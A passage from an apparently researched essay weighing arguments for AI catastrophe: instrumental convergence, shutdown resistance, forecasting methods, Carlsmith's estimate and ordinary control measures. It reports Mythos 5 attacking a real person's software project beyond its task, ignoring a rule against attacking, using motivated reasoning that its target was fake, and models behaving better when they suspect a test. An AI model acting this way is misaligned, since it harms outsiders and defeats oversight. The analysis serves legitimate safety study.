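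With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When left to continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). They note that developers would normally put such a rule in the main instructions rather than a summary, so this rate may overstate how often the model would ignore a direct order.

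The model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated were also poor. It often argued that the project must be a planted target because it contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a fictional setting, though the year really was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Mythos 5 used them more than the other models, including less capable ones, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" because the errors consistently favoured carrying on.

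This finding also makes a result from Mazeika and colleagues less reassuring. Most of the larger models they tested gave answers expressing a dislike of coercive power. Mythos 5 also gave the decent answer when asked, but acted differently in the middle of a difficult task.

### How other models compared

Like Mythos 5, five of the other six models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people, although this gap between words and actions depended partly on how the researchers worded the question. The sixth, Opus 5.5, never attacked. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that in Anthropic's own replays from one point in the original run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

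The institute built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the behaviour went beyond this incident, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The researchers also read the models' reasoning to find out why the models stopped when they did.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
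| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 held back mostly because an attack would have been wrong, and GPT-5.5 mostly because it would have been difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's dispositions might attack more often, and OpenAI's next two models in the table did.

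Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement is real. The later models were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't. GPT-6 Astra may instead have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet, because in 89% of runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, think this may have driven some of its behaviour. They remain concerned because the attacks broke the task's rules whether or not the targets were real, and because the model kept attacking, though less often, when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

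Other searches have found much less. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts from its own tests and training found four incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, and no others as serious. All four came from cybersecurity tests by the same outside partner, in which Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access.

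Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, compared with 60% for Mythos 5 in the simulations. Neither is an estimate of how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because the institute chose situations in which an attack was tempting, and in most of Anthropic's transcripts the model probably had no chance to attack anyone.

### Power as a means to the task

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its assigned task, though they say its motivation is hard to analyse. They suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. The attack came after the model's more direct attempts at the challenge had failed, which fits this explanation.

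The incident does involve power in the formal sense, because fake identities and access to someone else's software let an agent bring about outcomes that it couldn't before. Mythos 5 sought both at another person's expense. The convergence argument doesn't require an AI to want power for its own sake, as in Omohundro's example of a chess robot that breaks into computers because it wants to win at chess.

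Zvi Mowshowitz makes this connection about a different case in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. An internal OpenAI model got round its restrictions to finish its work, and the company took it offline. He calls the model's behaviour "early forms of instrumental convergence" and says events are going as people predicted.

Still, the motive affects how far such behaviour would go. Mythos 5 needed one piece of data, and once it had that, its goal would have given it no further reason to control anything. An AI with a goal lasting many years would have a reason to keep what it had gained. In terms of Thorstad's three claims, the incident is a real example of an AI pursuing power because it was useful, but not of an AI seeking so much power that people could never recover control.

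A simpler explanation doesn't involve planning from a goal. If training rewarded models for finishing tasks and rarely penalised their methods, it could have taught them persistence as a habit. A model with that habit would behave as Mythos 5 did in a cybersecurity challenge, but it might not seek survival or resources unless lacking them got in the way of an assignment.

### How far the evidence is from a catastrophic conclusion

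In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, published a month before the incident, Thorstad sets out the argument from experiments in three steps. First, some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. Second, some future systems will therefore probably resist it too, unless developers do a lot to prevent it. Third, some of those systems will therefore probably resist shutdown when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe if they were not shut down. Thorstad expects critics to accept the first two steps, and he objects to the third.

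His reasons concern the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which he treats as the most comprehensive available. He points out that nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept solving maths problems, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one of the thirteen models and was removed by clearer instructions. The July incident weakens the objection about harm, since the target was a real person, and the institute's 100 scenarios partly answer the objection about relying on one task. But an attack on one software project is far from a catastrophe, and a model willing to carry out such an attack might not be willing to cause a catastrophe.

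Thorstad uses his dog to show that preferences can change once someone objects. The dog likes to eat disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to. Likewise, an AI's willingness to keep working through an announced shutdown doesn't reveal what it would do if people urgently told it to stop and explained why. Their request would be evidence that something had gone wrong, and an AI that cared at all about the consequences would take it into account. Thorstad adds that although his dog sometimes disobeys him, it would not seriously harm him.

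Mythos 5's three attacks in 25 runs are troubling because they are a partial exception. The model had a clear statement that it shouldn't attack and evidence that a real person would suffer, but it sometimes attacked anyway. However, no person told it to stop. To support Thorstad's third step, experiments would have to show models ignoring an urgent and well-explained request from people with authority over them, across many kinds of task, when the models had good reason to think the harm would be very large. None of the experiments described here comes close to that.

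The institute ran Opus 5.5 through its scenarios 300 times without an attempted attack, but this does not rule out a low attack rate. If the model's true rate were 1% and the runs were independent, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attempts in 300 runs.

### Confirming a prediction and projecting a rate

Omohundro predicted in 2008 that a chess-playing machine would resist being unplugged and try to break into other computers. No machine at the time could have understood what that meant, and he had no series of measurements to extrapolate from. A model that attacks a stranger's software to win a hacking game is recognisably the kind of thing he had in mind, which counts in favour of the structural argument. How much it counts depends on whether other explanations predicted the same behaviour, and the explanation that models learn persistence in training does so about equally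 well.

The measured rates are weak evidence about how future models will behave. The rates for OpenAI's three models rose from 0% to 7% to 32%, which suggests a steep increase if extrapolated, while Anthropic's results since Mythos 5 suggest a rate of zero. Choosing between these trends requires an explanation that the rates don't provide, perhaps what each company changed in training or how well its models recognise tests.

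Test results could also contradict the structural argument. If it is right, an agent's resistance to shutdown should depend on how much survival would help with its goal. Researchers could vary this, for example by telling some models that nobody else will finish their work and others that an equally good successor will take over. They would need capable models that plan over long tasks and don't recognise the experiment. If resistance hardly differed between the two groups but changed a lot with the wording of the instructions, self-preservation as a means to a goal would be the wrong explanation for those models' resistance. If similar models, working towards many different goals, regularly passed up safe and useful opportunities to gain power, that would count against the claim that intelligent agents are likely to seek power.

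Defenders of Omohundro's prediction could attribute any reassuring result to training, because the prediction applies "unless explicitly counteracted" and every commercial model has had some training in good behaviour. To make the prediction testable, they would have to say beforehand how much training should be enough to remove the tendency. If a small amount reliably removed it, including in situations unlike those in training, the tendency might be real but would be a poor reason to expect a catastrophe.

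## Whether the case for catastrophe rests on extrapolation

No AI system has disempowered humanity, so nobody can estimate the likelihood of this by counting past cases. Critics who call the case for catastrophe mere extrapolation think its supporters have extended trends in capability and assumed the rest of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) instead argue, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, none of which works for human extinction caused by AI.

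### No past cases and no theory

Forecasters usually estimate a risk by induction from similar events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who make up what statisticians call a reference class. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution or accidents that killed large numbers of people as the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether developers will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

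The second way is deduction from a theory, which can work even for a disaster nobody has seen, such as a large asteroid impact. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extend the relation between size and frequency to large ones. Physics, with some help from nuclear test data, gives the size of impact that would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nothing similar exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and the estimates don't address loss of control.

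That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, was 0.38%.

A good forecasting record isn't enough to show whom to trust about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster was better.

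If this argument is right, it also weakens the charge that predictions of AI catastrophe are mere extrapolation. There is no series of AI catastrophes to extend, so anyone who predicts one must be relying at least partly on something else. The reassuring inference that AI will not end civilisation because no past technology has would fail for the same reason as the alarming inferences. Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked in the comments how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable.

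They answer that people who want governments to limit freedom have to justify it, so the burden of evidence falls on those who give high estimates. This may be a good principle for making laws, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate.

They are more favourable to forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores, because forecasters can check them against results. Their doubts therefore apply much more to what powerful AI would do than to whether developers will build it.

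### Whether guesses are worth having

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Someone who calls a risk negligible might mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Defenders also point out that forecasters have done well on events without a clear reference class. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% in late January and to 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24.

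This example doesn't help much with extinction, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. A better reason to use numbers is that they expose inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the power grid for a day at 1%. She also says that after such an attack she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is already ten times her overall estimate. She has to revise at least one of them, though the calculation doesn't reveal the true risk.

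A single number can also hide how much evidence supports it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star, and at most four do, which he calls its Plausibility. The gap between the two measures your ignorance. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, the probability of a star is one in three, but that number doesn't show the gap.

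Experts could answer questions about AI in the same way, by dividing their confidence between evidence for a catastrophe (C), evidence against it (N) and ignorance. Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), leaving ignorance out. He applies this to a study in which a concerned group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The table shows one way the two groups could see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and still give estimates that differ 250-fold.

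| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

In this case the groups would disagree only about how good the evidence *against* a catastrophe is. Nobody asked them the questions needed to test this, and Lohn thinks they probably also differed about the evidence for a catastrophe. Members of the concerned group were impressed that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while sceptics thought that sweeping changes are usually slow. Both are inductions from history. But the concerned group was also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments, so part of the disagreement was about how far to trust structural reasoning.

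Lohn's method has its own difficulties. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain that a catastrophe will occur. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If they represent evidence that no catastrophe will occur, a standard combination rule gives about 4%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts would still be quantifying things they can't know. He advises policymakers who ask an expert for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

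The strength of the evidence for the argument about AI varies by premise. There is a lot of evidence that capabilities are still growing, but much less evidence for or against the premise that a system able to take over would try to.

### Christiano's trends and Yudkowsky's mechanisms

Even forecasters who take the risk seriously disagree about which kind of reasoning to trust. Yudkowsky debated this in late 2021 with Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher. Christiano argued from the history of technology that when a field attracts many people and a lot of money, most of its progress comes in small steps, because people quickly find the easy improvements. A new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, and investors notice it before it overtakes its predecessor. He therefore expected AI systems to improve fairly continuously and predictably.

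Yudkowsky trusts models of how a process works more than extrapolation from trends, and has compared self-improving AI with a nuclear chain reaction. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.9 more to split, the reaction dies out. If it causes 1.1, the reaction grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 generations. Someone who had only measured reactions that died out could not predict this growth by extrapolating, but a physicist who understood neutrons could. Yudkowsky thinks AI could cross a similar threshold when it becomes good enough at improving AI.

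Christiano answered that physicists had excellent specific reasons to expect nuclear weapons to be an exception to gradual progress, and that he had not seen comparable reasons for AI. It is fair to ask for such reasons. A mechanism that might produce a sudden jump is a reason to expect one only if it operates in AI research, and measurements of how AI affects the speed of that research are still hard to interpret.

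But Christiano's method also has a reference class problem. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, so his rule would allow a sudden jump. If balloons and airships count, many more people were working on flight, so the rule would predict gradual progress. A defender can answer that jumps in small fields tend to average out across the whole economy. That makes sense for economic growth, but a jump in one small field could still matter a great deal if the field were nuclear weapons.

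Gradual progress also wouldn't make AI safe. If physicists had good reason to fear that a particle collider would create a black hole, it wouldn't help to tell them that the collider cost only a small share of world output, because the danger would depend on the physics. Christiano agrees that AI could be dangerous even if progress is smooth. He said that he was predicting how the performance of AI systems would grow, not that AI was harmless or that the risk would appear gradually. He also gave about a 30% probability to a fast takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in one year without first having doubled over a four-year period.

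The two men found it hard to agree on a test. They eventually bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025, as Christiano describes in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Yudkowsky won in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI announced models that had solved five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold.

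By the scoring they had discussed, an observer who had trusted both men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, because Yudkowsky had given the actual result twice the probability. If no AI had won gold, Christiano's weight would have risen by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano doubted that anyone should update this much on predictions that neither of them had thought about very carefully.

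The result is weaker evidence about their methods than it seems. Christiano had written in advance that the bet had little bearing on trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Yudkowsky hadn't derived his figure from a theory of mathematical reasoning, and said he would have to think more to give a better one. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) notes that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. With a less favorable set of problems, the same models might have missed gold.

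Extrapolation has worked well when the process behind a trend stays the same and the forecast is of the quantity measured, as when developers predict a large model's loss from the losses of small ones. But when reasoning models changed how developers were making progress, a forecast based on the earlier trend in capability was far too low.

Knowing the mechanism behind a trend helps most when the trend is about to reverse, as answer quality did in OpenAI's experiments with reward models, though we may still not know when it will reverse. Omohundro's prediction that machines would resist being unplugged has the same limitation, since he gave no date or probability.

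### Carlsmith's estimate with the trends taken for granted

Carlsmith's 2021 report shows how much of one estimate came from each kind of reasoning. He gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Main reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | Forecasts of AI progress to 2070 |
| Incentives | 80% | Planning is useful for many tasks |
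| Alignment difficulty | 40% | Training gives developers little direct control over goals, but testing may catch many problems |
| Power-seeking | 65% | Some developers will take risks, though earlier failures may have warned them |
| Disempowerment | 40% | People may or may not contain the damage |
| Catastrophe | 95% | Losing control unintentionally would probably ruin humanity's long-term prospects |

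The overall probability is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This gives roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The first premise rests mostly on trends. The second rests more on the usefulness of planning, but it now has market evidence too, since companies compete to sell AI agents that carry out long tasks. Granting both premises completely, and so being certain that developers will build such systems, would raise the chance of catastrophe only to about 10%. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the next three premises, which the table varies while keeping the first two at 100% and the last at 95%.

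| Alignment difficulty | Power-seeking | Disempowerment | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 40% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 40% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 65% | 40% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 49% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 69% |

A reader who accepts every capability forecast could reasonably end up almost anywhere in this table. Progress since 2021 has made it hard to justify very low probabilities for the first two premises, so they now matter less than the others.

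The three middle premises depend on what people would do as well as what AI systems would want, and much of Carlsmith's doubt about them concerns people. He expected smaller failures to give warning before the large ones, and noted that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. His threshold for serious power-seeking, $1 trillion of damage, is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he thought that was very different from humanity losing control for good. We can't predict from a capability trend or a theorem about power how well governments would respond to the first trillion dollars of damage.

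Carlsmith didn't put much weight on the exact figures. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He worried that people who multiply many probabilities may be reluctant to make any of them very high, which would push the product down. He also pointed out that the product is a lower bound, because his premises don't cover every way a catastrophe could happen.

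One of his doubts, however, made him less worried. The scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he had a sense that visions of the future of this type are usually wrong. This is also an extrapolation, from the poor record of past predictions.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for each premise. Raising the first two premises to 100% and keeping his old figures for the rest would give only 9.9%. He must therefore have become at least a little more worried about the later premises, unless he was giving more weight to scenarios outside the six.

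### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues turn the calculation round. They list the ways humanity could survive and ask how likely each is to fail. They describe four:

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: people ban the research that would make it that powerful.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
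- Oversight: people can reliably find and disable any AI that has destructive goals.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the risk is the product of their four chances of failure, each calculated assuming the earlier layers have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. At 90% each it is one in 10,000, and at 10% each it is about 66%.

Cappelen and colleagues use this to challenge optimists. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will prevent catastrophe. To keep the total risk below 5%, they must also be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work if AI became extremely powerful. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each layer faces serious difficulties, and conclude that the risk is significant, perhaps at least 5%.

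This method puts the burden of proof on people who expect to survive, and that change of framing affects the answer. Someone who knows nothing about any of the steps might answer 50% to every question. Those answers give a risk of 1.6% with Carlsmith's six premises but 6.25% with the four survival stories, even though the person knows no more in one case than in the other. Dividing a catastrophe into more steps makes it look less likely, and so does adding more ways to escape it.

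Dung objects that the list of escapes may be incomplete. For example, many superhuman AI systems with bad goals might stop one another from taking over. No human has ever conquered everyone else, partly for this reason. A fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would cut the 6.25% to about 3%. Adding an "everything else" category doesn't solve the problem, since nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of. Dung concludes that the survival method gives an upper bound on the risk, while arguments like Carlsmith's give a lower bound because they may leave out ways for things to go wrong. He suggests using both.

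In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their estimate to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You might list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons to stay away. The list is incomplete, but it would be strange if the friend missed the party for some entirely different reason. We can write such a list because we have often seen people miss parties. Narayanan and Kapoor say we lack this sort of experience with AI, since nobody has seen a civilisation live alongside superintelligent AI.

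Dung's two bounds are useful only if the probabilities behind them are reasonable and the bounds concern the same event. Carlsmith's 5% is for one kind of catastrophe by 2070, while the 6.25% from Cappelen and colleagues covers a few thousand years and includes the use of AI by terrorists. We therefore can't conclude that the risk lies between the two figures.

The survival method also depends on the structural premises, because it requires an estimate of how likely alignment is to fail. Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that failure is likely. Much like Thorstad, Svarc objects that the usefulness of power doesn't show that destroying humanity would serve an AI's goals best overall.

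Cappelen and colleagues reply that instrumental convergence need only lower the chance that alignment succeeds by a few percentage points. They suggest strengthening it with an assumption about how people will treat AI systems, which might face constant threat of deletion and have most of their goals frustrated. One would then multiply the chance that such systems seek power, the chance that people treat them very badly, and the chance that the two together lead to catastrophe. Invented values of 50%, 20% and 30% give 3%. The usefulness of power supports only the first estimate, since the second depends on what people do.

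### How the two kinds of reasoning depend on each other

Asteroid risk has the same basic form as the argument about AI. One part of the estimate says how often large asteroids arrive, and the other says what happens when one does:

P(catastrophe) = P(conditions arise) × P(catastrophe, if they do)

Measured trends are the best evidence about whether and when developers will build AI systems that plan well, understand their situation and have abilities that could give them power over people. Structural arguments address what would follow if they did. In their own forecasts, astronomers can estimate both the conditions and the consequences with well-tested methods. For AI, the evidence about the conditions has become much stronger since 2021, but no theory yet gives a reliable estimate of the consequences.

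If the first probability is close to zero, machines that would seize power are only a thought experiment, as Omohundro's chess robot was in 2008. If the second is close to zero, rapid gains in capability are no reason to expect this kind of catastrophe. Forecasters can also use structural reasoning to decide which trends to watch. For Carlsmith's takeover condition, better mathematics scores matter less than whether AI systems are improving at breaking into computers faster than people are improving at defending them.

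The two parts also affect each other, because faster progress leaves less time for work on alignment. If Carlsmith's first two premises were certain, and the lost time raised the probability of the third from 40% to 60%, the overall probability would be about 15% instead of 10%. Slow progress could have the opposite effect by giving people time to learn from small failures.

The case for catastrophe depends on extrapolation for its timing and urgency. A critic who showed that capabilities were about to level off would have a good answer to it for as long as they stayed level. But pointing out that the case relies on trends does not address how highly capable systems would behave once they existed.

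## Whether the danger is particular to advanced AI

A critic can accept that the case for catastrophe is more than extrapolation and still object that it describes nothing new, because people already live with powerful organisations, dangerous technologies and rapid change. Grace argues that the reasoning behind predictions of AI catastrophe also implies that companies will destroy the world. The economist Robin Hanson (2023) argues in *AI fear is mostly fear of future* that people who fear AI are mostly afraid of change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that institutions can control AI by ordinary means, as they have controlled electricity and other general-purpose technologies.

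### Companies and states

Grace in effect applies the specificity test by rewriting the argument for AI catastrophe with "corporation" in place of "AI". Companies pursue goals, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals society wants it to have. A company that cares only about revenue might serve its customers well until it has enough influence to profit from harming them. Companies can also do far more than any individual can, and they seek power. The rewritten argument therefore implies that companies will take control of the future from humanity. Grace thinks companies do pose real problems of this kind, but hardly anyone considers them a threat to human existence.

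She suggests three possible explanations. Companies consist of people, who can rein them in to some extent. Companies may also not be clever or coherent enough to take over. She argues that if one of these explains why companies are safe, the argument about AI has to include it and show that AI is different.

Coherence doesn't clearly separate advanced AI from large companies, since Hägele and colleagues found that language models become less consistent the longer they work on a task. Cleverness is a more plausible difference, but it matters how much cleverness the AI systems have in total. Grace points out that AI systems slightly more capable in total than the mathematician John von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. A large company falls between these two levels, and the rest of the world can still outthink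 it.

It matters most that companies consist of people, because a company can act only through its employees. Suppose a plan to seize control needs 500 employees, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Employees also have families, move to other firms and may go to prison if they break the law.

A human staff is a weak safeguard for outsiders, since some states have killed millions of people with the cooperation of their own officials. It is a much better safeguard against the disempowerment of everyone, because the staff would be among the victims.

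### Hanson's unaligned descendants

Hanson objects that people alive today could find themselves in conflict with more powerful descendants whose values they don't share, even if nobody ever built advanced AI. He assumes that human cultures are very flexible, that they have changed at roughly the speed of technology and the economy, and that this speed will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, 20 years would bring as much cultural change as 1,000 years do now.

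He compares this with the scenario in which a single AI rapidly improves itself and kills everyone, and finds three main differences. The AI is made of metal and mathematics, which he doubts matters much. The change happens much faster, which he considers implausible. And a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of people who have become obsolete.

In a longer essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson explains why he expects most AI systems to leave people alone. Working adults could kill all the retirees and take their savings. He thinks they refrain less out of kindness than because the law would punish them, others would disapprove, and anyone who started such a revolution could become the target of the next one. He expects the same pressures to apply to AI systems, which companies will design to fit into jobs that people do now.

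In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that AI systems will fit into the human economy to claiming that they will have humanlike values. He also doubts that laws protecting people would still work if AI systems held most of the hard power (the means to use force).

The example of the retirees supports Carlsmith's doubt. Workers have a selfish reason to protect retirees because they expect to retire themselves, whereas no AI system expects to become human. An AI system might, however, expect newer systems to replace it, and so prefer a world in which the strong respect the property of the obsolete. Any protection this gave people would depend on the newer systems seeing humans and outdated AI as the same kind of case.

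Carlsmith takes the rest of Hanson's argument more seriously but doesn't find it reassuring. If future people would have values that we would find horrifying even after careful reflection, that is a reason to worry about future people as well as AI. Hanson's comparison shows that a change of values across generations is not specific to AI, but it leaves open whether AI systems are more likely than human descendants to kill the generation before them. Hanson asks readers how sure they are that AI systems are more likely to do this, but gives little evidence that the two are equally likely.

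### AI as normal technology

Although Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal, they expect it to transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They accept that its capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that this has to end in a loss of control.

Their argument depends on distinguishing capability from power. Capability is what a system can do, while power is the ability to modify one's environment, which is close to the formal definition. An AI system might be able to run a company's finances better than any accountant. But if the bank rejects every payment above £1,000 that lacks a human signature, the system has very little power over the company's money, and a more intelligent version would face the same limit.

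On this view, loss of control takes two steps. Capable systems first acquire enough power to cause a catastrophe, and then use it against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they focus on alignment, hoping to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead try to keep capable systems from gaining so much power.

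They don't want a person to approve every action, because the person would soon become a rubber stamp or the company would lose business to a less careful rival. They prefer methods that engineers already use:

- Least privilege gives a system access only to what its task requires.
- Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold.
- Audits check it before and during use, and monitoring alerts people when its behaviour changes.
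- Reversible actions let people undo its mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor would also use simpler, more reliable AI systems to supervise more capable ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem particularly hard. They argue that redesigning itself wouldn't let an AI escape these limits, because many of them are outside the system.

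Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to encourage this kind of control, since poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious and did best. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went differently. It was hard to prove which harms the platforms' algorithms had caused, and regulators were slow to act. If a misaligned AI hid what it was doing, the harm it caused would also be harder to trace than the harm from a car crash.

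Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same view to misalignment. If a robot sent to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. A more sophisticated system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can look for it by examining a system's internal workings and by using other AI systems. The security measures that protect hospitals and power grids from human attackers would also provide some protection from AI.

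*AI as Normal Technology* calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the matter. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on events that no measurement can reveal in advance. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply posted to an online forum in 2026, objects that AI risk is more like nuclear war, since it will depend on billions of choices about how to use AI.

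Both comparisons are partly right. Researchers can investigate whether a training method produces deceptive systems, but not whether every company will use such systems carefully. In either case, calling a risk speculative doesn't mean it is small, and a 2% chance of an impact was a good reason to keep measuring.

### Whether ordinary controls are enough

The paperclip robot example is convincing if a system behaves the same way in tests as it does later. But a reward-seeking model like the late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested could pass many tests and still be unsafe to trust with more power.

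The July 2026 incident supports both sides. Cutting off internet access, an ordinary control, would have prevented Claude Mythos 5's attack, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But if AI safety specialists can leave a model able to reach real people, less careful organisations will too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment. The omission matters a great deal because armed forces would give AI systems power deliberately. *AI is Not Normal Technology* notes that the American armed forces already use AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor compare civilian AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one for nuclear weapons, partly because countries suffered the effects of their own accidents. The comparison works for accidents whose effects stay local, but less well for an AI that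 can copy itself onto computers abroad.

### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor made one testable prediction, that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They think that chess, where machines are far better than people, is unusual because speed matters so much in it, and that in many other tasks trained people are already close to the best performance that chance allows.

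Metaculus has compared teams of AI forecasters with teams of professionals since 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
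| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
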